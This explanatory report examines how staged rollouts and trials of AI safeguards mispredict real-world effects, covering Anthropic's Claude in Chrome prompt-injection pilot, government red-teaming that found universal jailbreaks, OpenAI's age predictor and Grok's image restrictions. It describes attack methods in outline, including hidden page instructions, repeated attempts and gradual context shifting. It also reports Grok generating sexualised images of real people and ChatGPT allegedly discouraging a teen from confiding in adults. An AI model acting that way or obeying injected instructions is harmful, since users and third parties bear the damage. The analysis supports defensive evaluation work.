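A trial's results also depend on where it takes place. Allcott describes two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, that admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher in hospitals outside the trials. For some patients there, drugs might have been the better treatment.

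Conditions change in a similar way when a safeguard moves from a developer's own chat app to the API. In the app, the developer writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and can see complaints. An API customer may add a long prompt about medicines, connect the model to a search engine or use it for tasks that take hours. Williams and colleagues blamed such differences for most of their largest forecast errors.

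Longer conversations give a model more chances to lapse, even if nothing else changes. In OpenAI's tests, its newer models followed the safety policy in about 99 percent of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. At a 99 percent rate, if lapses were independent, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 5 percent in a conversation with five responses and 63 percent in one with 100. Lapses probably cluster in practice, since a model that has accepted a false belief may repeat it. Either way, a trial on short chats reveals little about how the model will behave in conversations that last for hours.

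OpenAI recommends that evaluations match both the kind and the length of real use. If customers permit it, a developer can run a classifier offline on stored conversations from each product the classifier will cover, and examine the longest conversations separately. A developer without such conversations can at least test with each customer's system prompt and tools.

Public collections of conversations are a weaker substitute. Before testing whether WildChat could predict current behaviour, OpenAI said it might not, because people who volunteer their chats may leave out sensitive subjects and AI use has changed since they shared them.

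### Effects that appear only at scale

Some problems appear only when many people have the measure. In a 1 percent trial, one reviewer may be able to check all 59 flags a day. At full deployment there are 5,900 a day. If the company hires no more reviewers, people who appeal against a wrongful block may wait weeks instead of hours. A safeguard that seemed tolerable in the trial then becomes much more harmful, even though the classifier is no less accurate, because the company no longer corrects its mistakes in time.

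Users also influence one another. Suppose an age predictor covers a random 1 percent of pupils. In a class of 30, a pupil in the trial has only a 25 percent chance of having a classmate in it too. After a full launch, the whole class can tell each other which answers make ChatGPT treat someone as an adult. The trial can't measure the effect of this sharing because the affected pupils rarely meet.

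Comparing users with and without the measure won't reveal these effects, however many users are included. To look for them, a developer can check whether it has enough staff to handle the expected flags and appeals, and test its systems under full load. For effects that spread between people, it can turn the measure on for everyone in a few schools or towns instead of for a few people everywhere.

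### Results that people select because they look good

A forecast can also fail because someone chose the most favourable result. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared two sets of randomised trials of nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. One set came from academic journals. The other came from two American teams that design nudges for government agencies and had kept records of all their trials, most of them unpublished.

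| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average increase in the desired behaviour | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap between the two sets of trials to selective publication. A trial with a few hundred people produces a statistically significant result only if the measured effect is large, and some effects look large by chance. The researchers estimate that trials without a significant result were ten times less likely to be published. The two sets also tested different nudges, so the gap doesn't show that nudges lose five-sixths of their effect when governments adopt them.

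DellaVigna and Linos estimate that without publication bias, the average in the journals would have been 3.9 points instead of 8.7. Publication bias therefore explains about 60 to 70 percent of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, the academic trials more often used personal contact. These shares are uncertain because the corrected average has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to over 7. An earlier version of the paper, *RCTs to Scale* (2020), concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap.

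The study doesn't measure what happens when one organisation expands a successful trial, so it is no basis for predicting how much an AI safeguard will weaken after launch. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) correctly cites it for smaller effects at scale than people had expected, but much of the disappointment came from expectations based on inflated results. Academic researchers predicted a median effect of 4 points for the government trials, while nudge practitioners predicted 1.95.

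An AI developer can make the same mistake without publishing anything. Suppose it tests ten versions of a classifier on 100 attacks each, and every version has a true catch rate of 80 percent. By chance, the highest of the ten scores will average about 86 percent. If the developer launches the version with that score, the catch rate will seem to fall by about six points, although neither the classifier nor its users have changed. With 1,000 attacks per version, the highest score would average only about 82 percent.

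The developer can avoid this mistake by retesting the chosen version on new attacks and using only the second result as its forecast. It should also record the versions that did badly, as the government teams did with their nudges. Outsiders can't correct the results of published safeguard trials in the same way unless they know how many other trials the developer ran.

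## Does a trial show how attackers will respond?

Retesting a classifier on new attacks reliably predicts its miss rate after launch only if real attackers behave like the testers. Real attackers look for whatever gets through and do more of it, so the miss rate can rise even if nobody changes the classifier.

Suppose a classifier misses 5 percent of a common type of attack and 60 percent of a rarer type. If the rarer type makes up 2 percent of attacks during the trial, the overall miss rate is

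0.98 × 5 percent + 0.02 × 60 percent ≈ 6 percent

If attackers then discover the weakness and make half of their attacks the rarer type, the miss rate rises to about 33 percent. The mix of harmless requests can also change between a trial and a launch, but it doesn't tend to shift towards the ones the classifier gets wrong.

### Why attackers may ignore a small trial

Finding a way past a safety measure takes work. Suppose the work costs an attacker *K*, and the method would earn *V* if it could reach every user. In a trial that covers a share *c* of users, it earns only about *c* × *V*, so the work pays off only when

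*c* × *V* > *K*

Suppose a method of getting around the safety measure costs $10,000 to develop and would earn an attacker $200,000 at full scale. During a trial on 1 percent of users, it would earn only $2,000, so the attacker has no reason to start developing it until coverage passes 5 percent.

This calculation fits attacks on a product's users, but someone who wants the product's help with a fraud, for instance, can use an account without the new measure. As experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues warned, attackers who already have a working method may also save it for later, because using it early would show the developer what to fix.

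Partial coverage can also help attackers prepare. Someone with one protected and one unprotected account can compare their responses and learn which refusals come from the new measure. Anthropic gave government testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, and reports that they could develop attacks on the less protected versions and then refine them against the more protected ones. The testers had much more information than two accounts would provide, so an ordinary attacker would gain less. A shadow deployment doesn't allow this comparison because every user still gets the ordinary answer.

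### The Claude for Chrome pilot

In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced access for 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. Anthropic introduced the product and its safeguards together in stages, so people outside the pilot weren't exposed to the new danger.

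Anthropic ran the pilot because internal tests can't reproduce all the requests people make, the sites they visit and the ways malicious content appears there, and because attackers keep inventing new methods. This is also the main argument for limited trials in general. A pilot lets the developer see real attacks before most users are exposed to them.

The argument is strongest for attacks that don't target the pilot. Other companies were already introducing browser agents, so someone could place hidden instructions on a website for any agent that visited. Suppose each of the 1,000 users gave Claude five tasks a day and one task in 10,000 led to such a page. In the three months before the first expansion, Claude would have encountered about 45 attacks, enough to learn something about the attackers' methods. If the rate were one in a million, it would probably have encountered none.

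Anthropic's precautions made the pilot a poor target for attackers. The company looked for trusted testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites, and blocked some risky categories of site. This was sensible protection for the testers, but it left attackers less to steal than they might get from later users. A low number of successful attacks in this group would therefore be weak evidence that the product was ready for everyone.

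Anthropic's announcements about the extension don't include the number of real attacks that testers encountered. The company says the library of attacks it uses in training comes from real-world monitoring, automated attackers and outside red-teamers, but the published success rates all come from tests.

### How the success rates changed

Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In these tests, Claude worked in an autonomous mode, which asks the user for fewer confirmations. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7 percent to zero.

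Willison (2025) wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that a failure rate of 11.2 percent was still catastrophic. Two days earlier, he had predicted that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely.

On 24 November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It had tested the original and improved safeguards against the same automated attacker, which combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, the improved safeguards cut the share of successful attacks from 7.6 to 1.4 percent. Anthropic still called a rate of around 1 percent a meaningful risk and wrote that no browser agent is immune.

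The extension became available on all paid plans on 18 December, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. It left beta in August 2026, and Claude could act without approval for every step. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that Anthropic had by then retired the test it developed for the pilot, because none of the test's attacks succeeded against the newest models, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

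| Test | Model | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6 percent | 11.2 percent |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 7.6 percent | 1.4 percent |
| August 2026, professional attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6 percent | 16.7 percent |
| August 2026, professional attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8 percent | 0 percent |

The weaker protection is the pilot's original safeguards in the November row and the model alone in both August 2026 rows. For the stronger protection in August 2026, Opus 4.5 had the best safeguards available in November 2025, and Opus 5 had newer ones.

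The results for Opus 4.5 show how much a miss rate depends on the attacks. In November 2025 the model alone failed 8 percent of the time, so the improved safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against the professional attacks, they stopped about one in twenty. The two tests used different graders and settings, so the comparison is rough. But Anthropic says the newer grading process produces fewer false positives, which should, if anything, lower the measured success rate. Better attacks therefore most likely explain the increase.

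Neither figure is the rate ordinary users would have experienced, since most malicious pages are probably less sophisticated than a professional red-teamer's attacks. The same caution applies to low attack success rates. Anthropic's help page gives a rate below 0.08 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, in a test that Anthropic says combined known effective techniques. With the newest safeguards, 0.3 percent of the professional attacks succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

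The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the model across 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios. The rule gives no limit for kinds of attack that the test didn't include.

Attackers can also succeed more often by trying repeatedly. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time, so some targets were probably much harder than others. A developer that reports only the single-attempt rate leaves out how often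 a persistent attacker succeeds. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.2 didn't show how success rates changed with repeated attempts, and that Google published only relative improvements for Gemini 3.

### Paying people to attack

A developer can pay people to attack a measure instead of waiting for criminals to do so. The reward doesn't depend on how many users the measure covers, so these people have one less reason to ignore a small trial. In the earlier example, a $15,000 bounty would make $10,000 of work worthwhile for someone confident of success, even before the measure reached any customers.

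Paid attackers can also adapt during a test, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper published on 13 November 2026, in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in practice. A model may refuse at first, then comply after the user has gradually changed the context.

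The natural measure for such a test is how many hours or attempts it takes to find a bypass. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used this measure across several generations of models. Computer Weekly reports that AISI found a way past every system it tested, but the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. That is an improvement, although several hours is still little work for a well-funded group.

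Effort also depends on the tools available. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), AISI developed a more powerful attack method in February 2026, after paid attackers had found no universal jailbreak in the second generation of Constitutional Classifiers. A clean result from a bounty programme may therefore become outdated even if the safety measure doesn't change.

### What government testers found

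AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had much more access than ordinary bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company provided:

- prototypes of safeguards before they went live
- models with different levels of protection, including none
- details of the safeguards' design, known weaknesses and the rules on prohibited content
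- the classifiers' scores during testing

Testers could see from the scores how close an attack had come to working, while an ordinary user would have seen only whether it worked. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's testers had similar access, including prototypes and models without guardrails, while they examined GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025.

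The two institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after deployment. Some inputs got past the early classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched those gaps. It also improved its detection in response to disguised requests. The testers built an automated system that turned a weaker attack into an effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published its account in September 2025.

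One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, because it concluded that blocking that particular attack wouldn't solve the problem. A small live trial probably wouldn't have prompted this change, because the attack took considerable skill to develop and a criminal would have had no reason to report it.

Anthropic also found that working repeatedly with the same testers uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did, and it kept in daily contact with them during critical phases. The testing led to changes, but the company doesn't say how much each repair reduced the success of attacks or estimate the remaining miss rate.

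This kind of testing depends on agreements that can lapse. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and a British official confirmed the request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. AISI had already said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

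By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that the government didn't name all of them. A developer that relies on one outside institute could lose its best testers just before a launch.

### What each method can estimate

| Method | What it can estimate | What it may miss |
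|---|---|---|
| Small live trial | How often users encounter attacks already in circulation | Attackers who wait for more users |
| Fixed set of attacks | Whether a new version resists known attacks better than the old one | New methods |
| Bounties and paid red-teaming | The effort needed to find a bypass | Attackers with more skill, time or money |
| Government testing with inside access | Weaknesses in the design | How often people without that access succeed |

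Developers have reason to use both public bounty programmes, which bring in many different reports, and specialist teams, which are better at finding subtle weaknesses. Even together, they can't show that a safeguard will hold against every future attacker. Anthropic thinks full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

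How much harm a bypass does therefore depends partly on how long it stays open. Suppose attackers need an average of *T* days to find a new bypass after each repair, and the developer needs *R* days to notice and repair it. A bypass is then open for a share of the time equal to

*R* / (*T* + *R*)

If attackers take 60 days to find a bypass and the developer takes 20 days to repair it, a bypass is open 25 percent of the time. Making the safeguard take twice as long to break reduces this to 14 percent, while repairing each bypass in two days reduces it to about 3 percent. Fast repair helps less against rare disasters, because one successful request for a weapon may be enough to cause one, and the developer can't repair a bypass it doesn't know about.

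Since the bypass reported three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic has set up a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and promised to monitor the main channels for reporting them around the clock. It plans to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It also promised to share new safeguards with government testers, who can check whether a quick fix also stops close variants of the reported attack.

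## What does a gradual rollout cost the people it has not reached?

Unlike attackers, who can choose to wait until a safety measure covers more users, the people it should protect have no choice about waiting, and many don't know that they are waiting. The gradual launch of OpenAI's age predictor for ChatGPT disadvantages both teenagers who still have the adult version and adults whom the predictor mistakes for teenagers.

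### From the announcement to October 2026

OpenAI announced its age predictor on 16 September 2025, while it faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. 404 Media's *ChatGPT will guess your age and might require ID for age verification* reports the allegation that ChatGPT had urged the boy not to talk to adults about what he was going through. OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

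The first measure was parental controls, which OpenAI made available to all ChatGPT users at the end of September. They work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, such controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families.

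OpenAI began testing the age predictor around November 2025, and it placed some adults in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes this as an ongoing problem that didn't prevent the wider launch on 20 January 2026. That launch was global except for the EU, where the feature was due to follow within weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026).

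It is unclear when OpenAI's age predictor became available in the EU. *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, which OpenAI wrote after the January launch, still promised it "soon". OpenAI's current help article, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, describes identity checks for Italy, so the predictor has evidently reached at least one EU country.

| Date | Step | Teenagers it did not yet protect |
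|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces age prediction | All |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls | Those without a linked parent |
| About November 2025 | Tests of the predictor | Those outside the tests |
| 20 January 2026 | Wider launch | Those in the EU and those the predictor misses |
| 2026, date unclear | EU launch | Those the predictor misses |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Those whose accounts the new features had not reached |
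| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI announces further protections | Those waiting for a rollout "in the next few weeks" |

Eighteen weeks passed between the announcement and the January launch, but staging accounts for only part of that time. OpenAI was still building the predictor until about November, so a simultaneous launch could have shortened the wait by at most about two months for most teenagers, and by somewhat more for those in the EU.

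The delay also didn't affect all teenagers equally. Those who gave an age under 18 when they signed up received extra safeguards automatically. The predictor matters most for teenagers who registered as adults, because ChatGPT otherwise treats them as adults.

### How the predictor works

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the predictor uses account age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. It may also use the general topics of conversation. None of these signals proves anyone's age, so a teacher who opens a new account and prepares lessons late at night may look much like a pupil to the predictor.

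When ChatGPT moves an account to the teen version, it notifies the user by email and in the app. The user can still use ChatGPT, but the teen version restricts content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play and unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also defaults to this safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

An adult can appeal in the account settings through Persona, an outside company that verifies age. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting the user's age.

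For some adults, the age check is more of a burden than the restrictions. TechRadar quoted a Reddit user who threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. An adult who refuses the check can keep using ChatGPT, but with protections meant for teenagers.

The predictor can also change its classification later. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it now keeps checking new signals. Each check may catch a teenager it missed, but may also misclassify an adult. If it misclassified half a percent of the remaining adults each month, it would have misclassified about 6 percent after a year.

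### How often is it wrong?

OpenAI's announcements and help article give no error rates. The most widely repeated figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, that the predictor classified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. Keegan doesn't explain how OpenAI measured this, on which accounts or with what threshold, so the figure remains unconfirmed. If it is correct, about one teenager in eight would keep the adult version even after the rollout is complete.

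Outside tests have given a worse impression. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about middle school, summer camps and other subjects typical of that age. In some prompts, they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers but never moved an account to the teen version.

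The test doesn't establish how often the predictor misses minors. If it missed only 12 percent of them, it would miss three independent accounts in a row about 0.2 percent of the time, but these accounts weren't independent, since the same organisation created them and ran similar scripts on them. They were also new, and the predictor uses patterns that may take longer than a week to appear. The test does show that telling ChatGPT one's age is not always enough to get the safer version, although OpenAI had promised to choose that version when it had incomplete information.

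As with misuse classifiers, an age predictor's false positives are easier to find than its misses. An adult wrongly classed as a minor can reveal the error by verifying their age, while a teenager who keeps the adult version has little reason to complain.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has one million accounts registered as adult, 50,000 of which belong to teenagers. Its predictor catches 80 percent of the teenagers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the adults. These rates are invented and are not estimates for ChatGPT.

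A simultaneous launch would immediately move 40,000 teenagers and 19,000 adults to the teen version. Nearly a third of those moved would be adults, even though the predictor classifies 98 percent of adults correctly. The other 10,000 teenagers would keep the adult version under either strategy.

Now suppose the company covers 5 percent of accounts for four weeks, 25 percent for the next four and 50 percent for another four before it covers everyone.

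| Weeks | Coverage | Teenagers waiting whom the predictor would catch | Weeks of protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5 percent | 38,000 | 152,000 |
| 5 to 8 | 25 percent | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 9 to 12 | 50 percent | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | | | 352,000 |

The 40,000 teenagers wait an average of nearly nine weeks for protection. The benefit to adults depends on what the company learns. If it halves the false positive rate after the first stage while still catching as many teenagers, it wrongly flags about 10,000 adults in total instead of 19,000. For each of those 9,000 adults spared an identity check, teenagers go without protection for a combined total of about 39 weeks. If the predictor doesn't improve, the company wrongly flags just as many adults, but later.

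Most of those weeks would pass without a serious problem. The Cyberbullying Research Center cites OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 that more than 1.2 million people discussed suicide with ChatGPT each week. That was roughly 0.15 percent of at least 800 million weekly users. If teenagers in the example discussed suicide at the same rate, about 530 of the lost weeks would include such a conversation. The adult version also has safeguards for these conversations, so waiting would cause harm only where the teen version would have helped more.

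Shortening each stage from four weeks to one cuts the loss from 352,000 weeks to 88,000. The first stage would still flag 950 adults by mistake, and even if only half of them verified their age, engineers would have 475 errors to study. A longer first stage makes sense mainly if the predictor needs more time to observe behaviour.

### Announced but not yet active

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which turns on settings, classifiers and other features for users OpenAI knows or believes to be between 13 and 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), these features include a study mode, break reminders and limits on romantic language. OpenAI also planned to add eating disorders to the subjects it alerts parents about.

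The new features reached teenagers gradually. The eating-disorder alerts became active on 10 September, 23 days after the announcement, and some features took more than four weeks. The Youth AI Safety Institute criticises OpenAI for not telling parents when each feature went live. A parent who read the August announcement could reasonably have assumed that an alert would come, and so watched less closely. In that case, the gradual launch would have left the teenager worse off than if OpenAI had not yet announced anything. The company could avoid this by showing in each account which protections are active.

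Live experiments can also intrude on the people they are supposed to help. While a tester posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and heard voices, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred, as part of a test of a new version. A developer can exclude conversations about a crisis from such comparisons, but it then learns less about those conversations.

### Alerts that came late or not at all

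A protection can fail even after it reaches every intended account. OpenAI's parental alerts are meant to tell a linked parent when a teenager's conversation suggests a serious risk. The institute tested them in two ways.

Testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account. They posed as four teenagers aged 13 to 17 who were in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations were all explicit and lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

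The institute also ran its usual set of mental-health prompts over several weeks, before and after the launch. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

| Test | Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts, up to one hour each | Not counted, but every conversation was explicit | None |
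| Account of a 13-year-old, before the launch | 541 of 990 | Two, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| Account of a 13-year-old, after the launch | 251 of 450 | Two, each within an hour of testing on the subject |

OpenAI disputes the results. In a statement to Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026), it argued that most of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active. The company told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated a help article to say so. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also mentioned a technical problem that may have delayed messages.

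The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusions. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched. That confirmation doesn't answer the objection, since a fully launched feature can still take time to reach a newly linked account.

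OpenAI's explanation, the three-hour delay, fits part of the evidence. The institute believes that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations, because only the accounts with such a history produced any. But those accounts had probably also been linked the longest, so the delay could produce much the same pattern. The delay doesn't explain the lack of alerts on new accounts linked for more than three hours, though the institute doesn't say how many of these there were. A better test would be to link new accounts a day in advance and then hold a single explicit conversation on each.

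The delay can't explain why the first alert before the launch took three hours and the second took three days, unless the technical problem caused the difference. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, and its staff review every flagged conversation first. Both alerts after the launch met that target, which suggests an improvement, though two alerts are too few to establish one.

More alerts would not always be better. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. Human review may prevent some harmful alerts, but it takes time.

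The institute also compared ChatGPT's answers before and after the launch. On the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline less often after the launch (23 percent of answers, down from 33) but encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult more often (94 percent, up from 87). The reviewers considered much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a tester with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories.

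The institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two tests, so the teen features may not have caused the decline in hotline referrals. A holdout group would have distinguished between the two explanations. The institute receives some of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation but retains control over its findings.

These results show why coverage alone is a poor measure of protection. If an alert system reaches parents in one crisis out of ten, giving it to every linked family prevents no more harm than giving a perfect system to a tenth of those families. Neither system covers teenagers without a linked parent.

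### Should OpenAI have moved faster?

OpenAI had good reasons to start with only some users. An age predictor trained on past accounts may misjudge current ones, and every adult it mistakes for a minor faces restrictions or an identity check. OpenAI says deployment helps it learn which signals improve accuracy. Altman (2025) also emphasises in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* how important privacy is as people tell chatbots increasingly personal things. An inaccurate predictor makes more adults choose between that privacy and full access.

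The law was another reason for a slower launch in Europe. In its January announcement, OpenAI cited regional requirements for the EU but did not specify them. But there was also legal pressure to move faster. J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, notes that European regulators had opened inquiries into whether AI systems adequately protect children. A legal obstacle to predicting age need not delay protections for teenagers who have already given their real age.

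The strongest reason for caution is OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content for adults and rely on the predictor to keep minors away from it. A teenager whom the predictor missed would be able to get material that ChatGPT had previously refused to produce. Keegan reports that the company's council of mental-health experts unanimously opposed the plan, and that OpenAI later delayed it. Holding back adult content until the predictor is accurate protects teenagers, but they remain unprotected for as long as the predictor itself is delayed.

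The case for a faster launch is that mistakes about adults are easier to correct than mistakes about teenagers. An adult classified as a teenager can usually fix the error with a selfie, while a parent may never learn that a teenager has the adult version. OpenAI has also promised to put teen safety before privacy and freedom, which favours misclassifying more adults as teenagers. J asks what accuracy is good enough when a system may mistake a 13-year-old for an adult, and OpenAI has not published an answer.

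OpenAI could also have started with the clearest cases across all accounts. In the worked example, suppose a stricter threshold catches half of the teenagers and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of adults. Applied to every account, it would protect 25,000 teenagers on the first day and inconvenience 1,900 adults, while the ordinary threshold applied to 5 percent of accounts would protect 2,000 teenagers and inconvenience 950 adults. The company could then lower the threshold as the predictor improved.

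Some protections don't depend on knowing a user's age. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and could end chats in which someone appeared fixated on violence. For teenagers, it would also restrict practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question seemed harmless, as CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports. A 15-year-old registered as an adult will get the general limits as soon as they arrive, but will get the weapons restrictions only if the predictor classifies them as a minor.

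## Can a measure work if only some products carry it?

When the age predictor moves a teenager to ChatGPT's teen version, the teenager gets the same protection whether or not the predictor has reached anyone else. If OpenAI doubles the number of accounts covered, the benefit roughly doubles. Other measures depend much more on whether other products have them too. A filter against fake nude pictures is meant to protect the people in the pictures, and it does nothing for them if the user gets the same picture from another app. As long as many AI products leave no watermark, a text without one may still come from a chatbot.

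### How displacement reduces the benefit

Displacement is the movement of harmful use from a product that has a safety measure to one that lacks it. Suppose people make 1,000 requests a day for fake nude pictures, 800 of them on products with a filter and 200 on products without one. If a share *m* of the people whom the filter refuses get their picture elsewhere, the measure prevents this share of the harm:

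*c* × *d* × (1 − *m*)

Here *c* is the share of harmful requests that people make on covered products, and *d* is the filter's catch rate. Even if *d* is 100 percent, displacement can remove most of the benefit.

| Refused requests that succeed elsewhere | Pictures prevented per day | Share of all pictures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 80 percent |
| A quarter | 600 | 60 percent |
| Half | 400 | 40 percent |
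| Nine in ten | 80 | 8 percent |

The result can be worse if the developer knows only how much ordinary traffic the filter covers. People who want these pictures may already prefer the unfiltered products, so a filter on 80 percent of all traffic might cover only 30 percent of the harmful requests, even before anyone switches products to avoid it.

How many people switch to a product without the measure depends on how easy switching is and on what that product can do. Switching to another app from the same company takes a minute. But someone who wants help with a sophisticated cyberattack gains little from an unprotected model that can't carry one out, so a misuse classifier on only the most capable models may lose little of its effect when people switch. Image filters are much easier to avoid because many image generators can edit a photograph.

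### The restrictions on Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. People can use it on the social network X, where it also answers public posts, or through a separate app and website. Around the start of 2026, X users were asking it to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised or nudified images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*.

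On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Subscribers have given their card details, so in theory they would be easier to identify if they misused the feature (Fortune, 2026). But the separate Grok app still generated images for people without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

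The restriction was incomplete even on X. Free users could no longer request an edit by replying to Grok in public, but Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed that they could still edit images on the desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the X app.

On 14 January, X announced a second restriction that would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This one also applied to subscribers. TechSpot adds that X planned to block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where such images are illegal, including the UK. Because this block depends on the user's location, it wouldn't stop someone in another country from generating such an image of a person in Britain.

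| Date | What X restricted | What reportedly stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Free users' public requests to Grok for images | Editing on the desktop site and in the X app, and the separate Grok app and website |
| 14 January 2026 | Edits that put real people in revealing clothing, for all users, plus a block by country on generating such images | The separate Grok app and website |

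The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the second restriction didn't work yet. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* found that X seemed to have finally introduced some protection, but the separate app and website still appeared to produce "undress"-style images and pornography.

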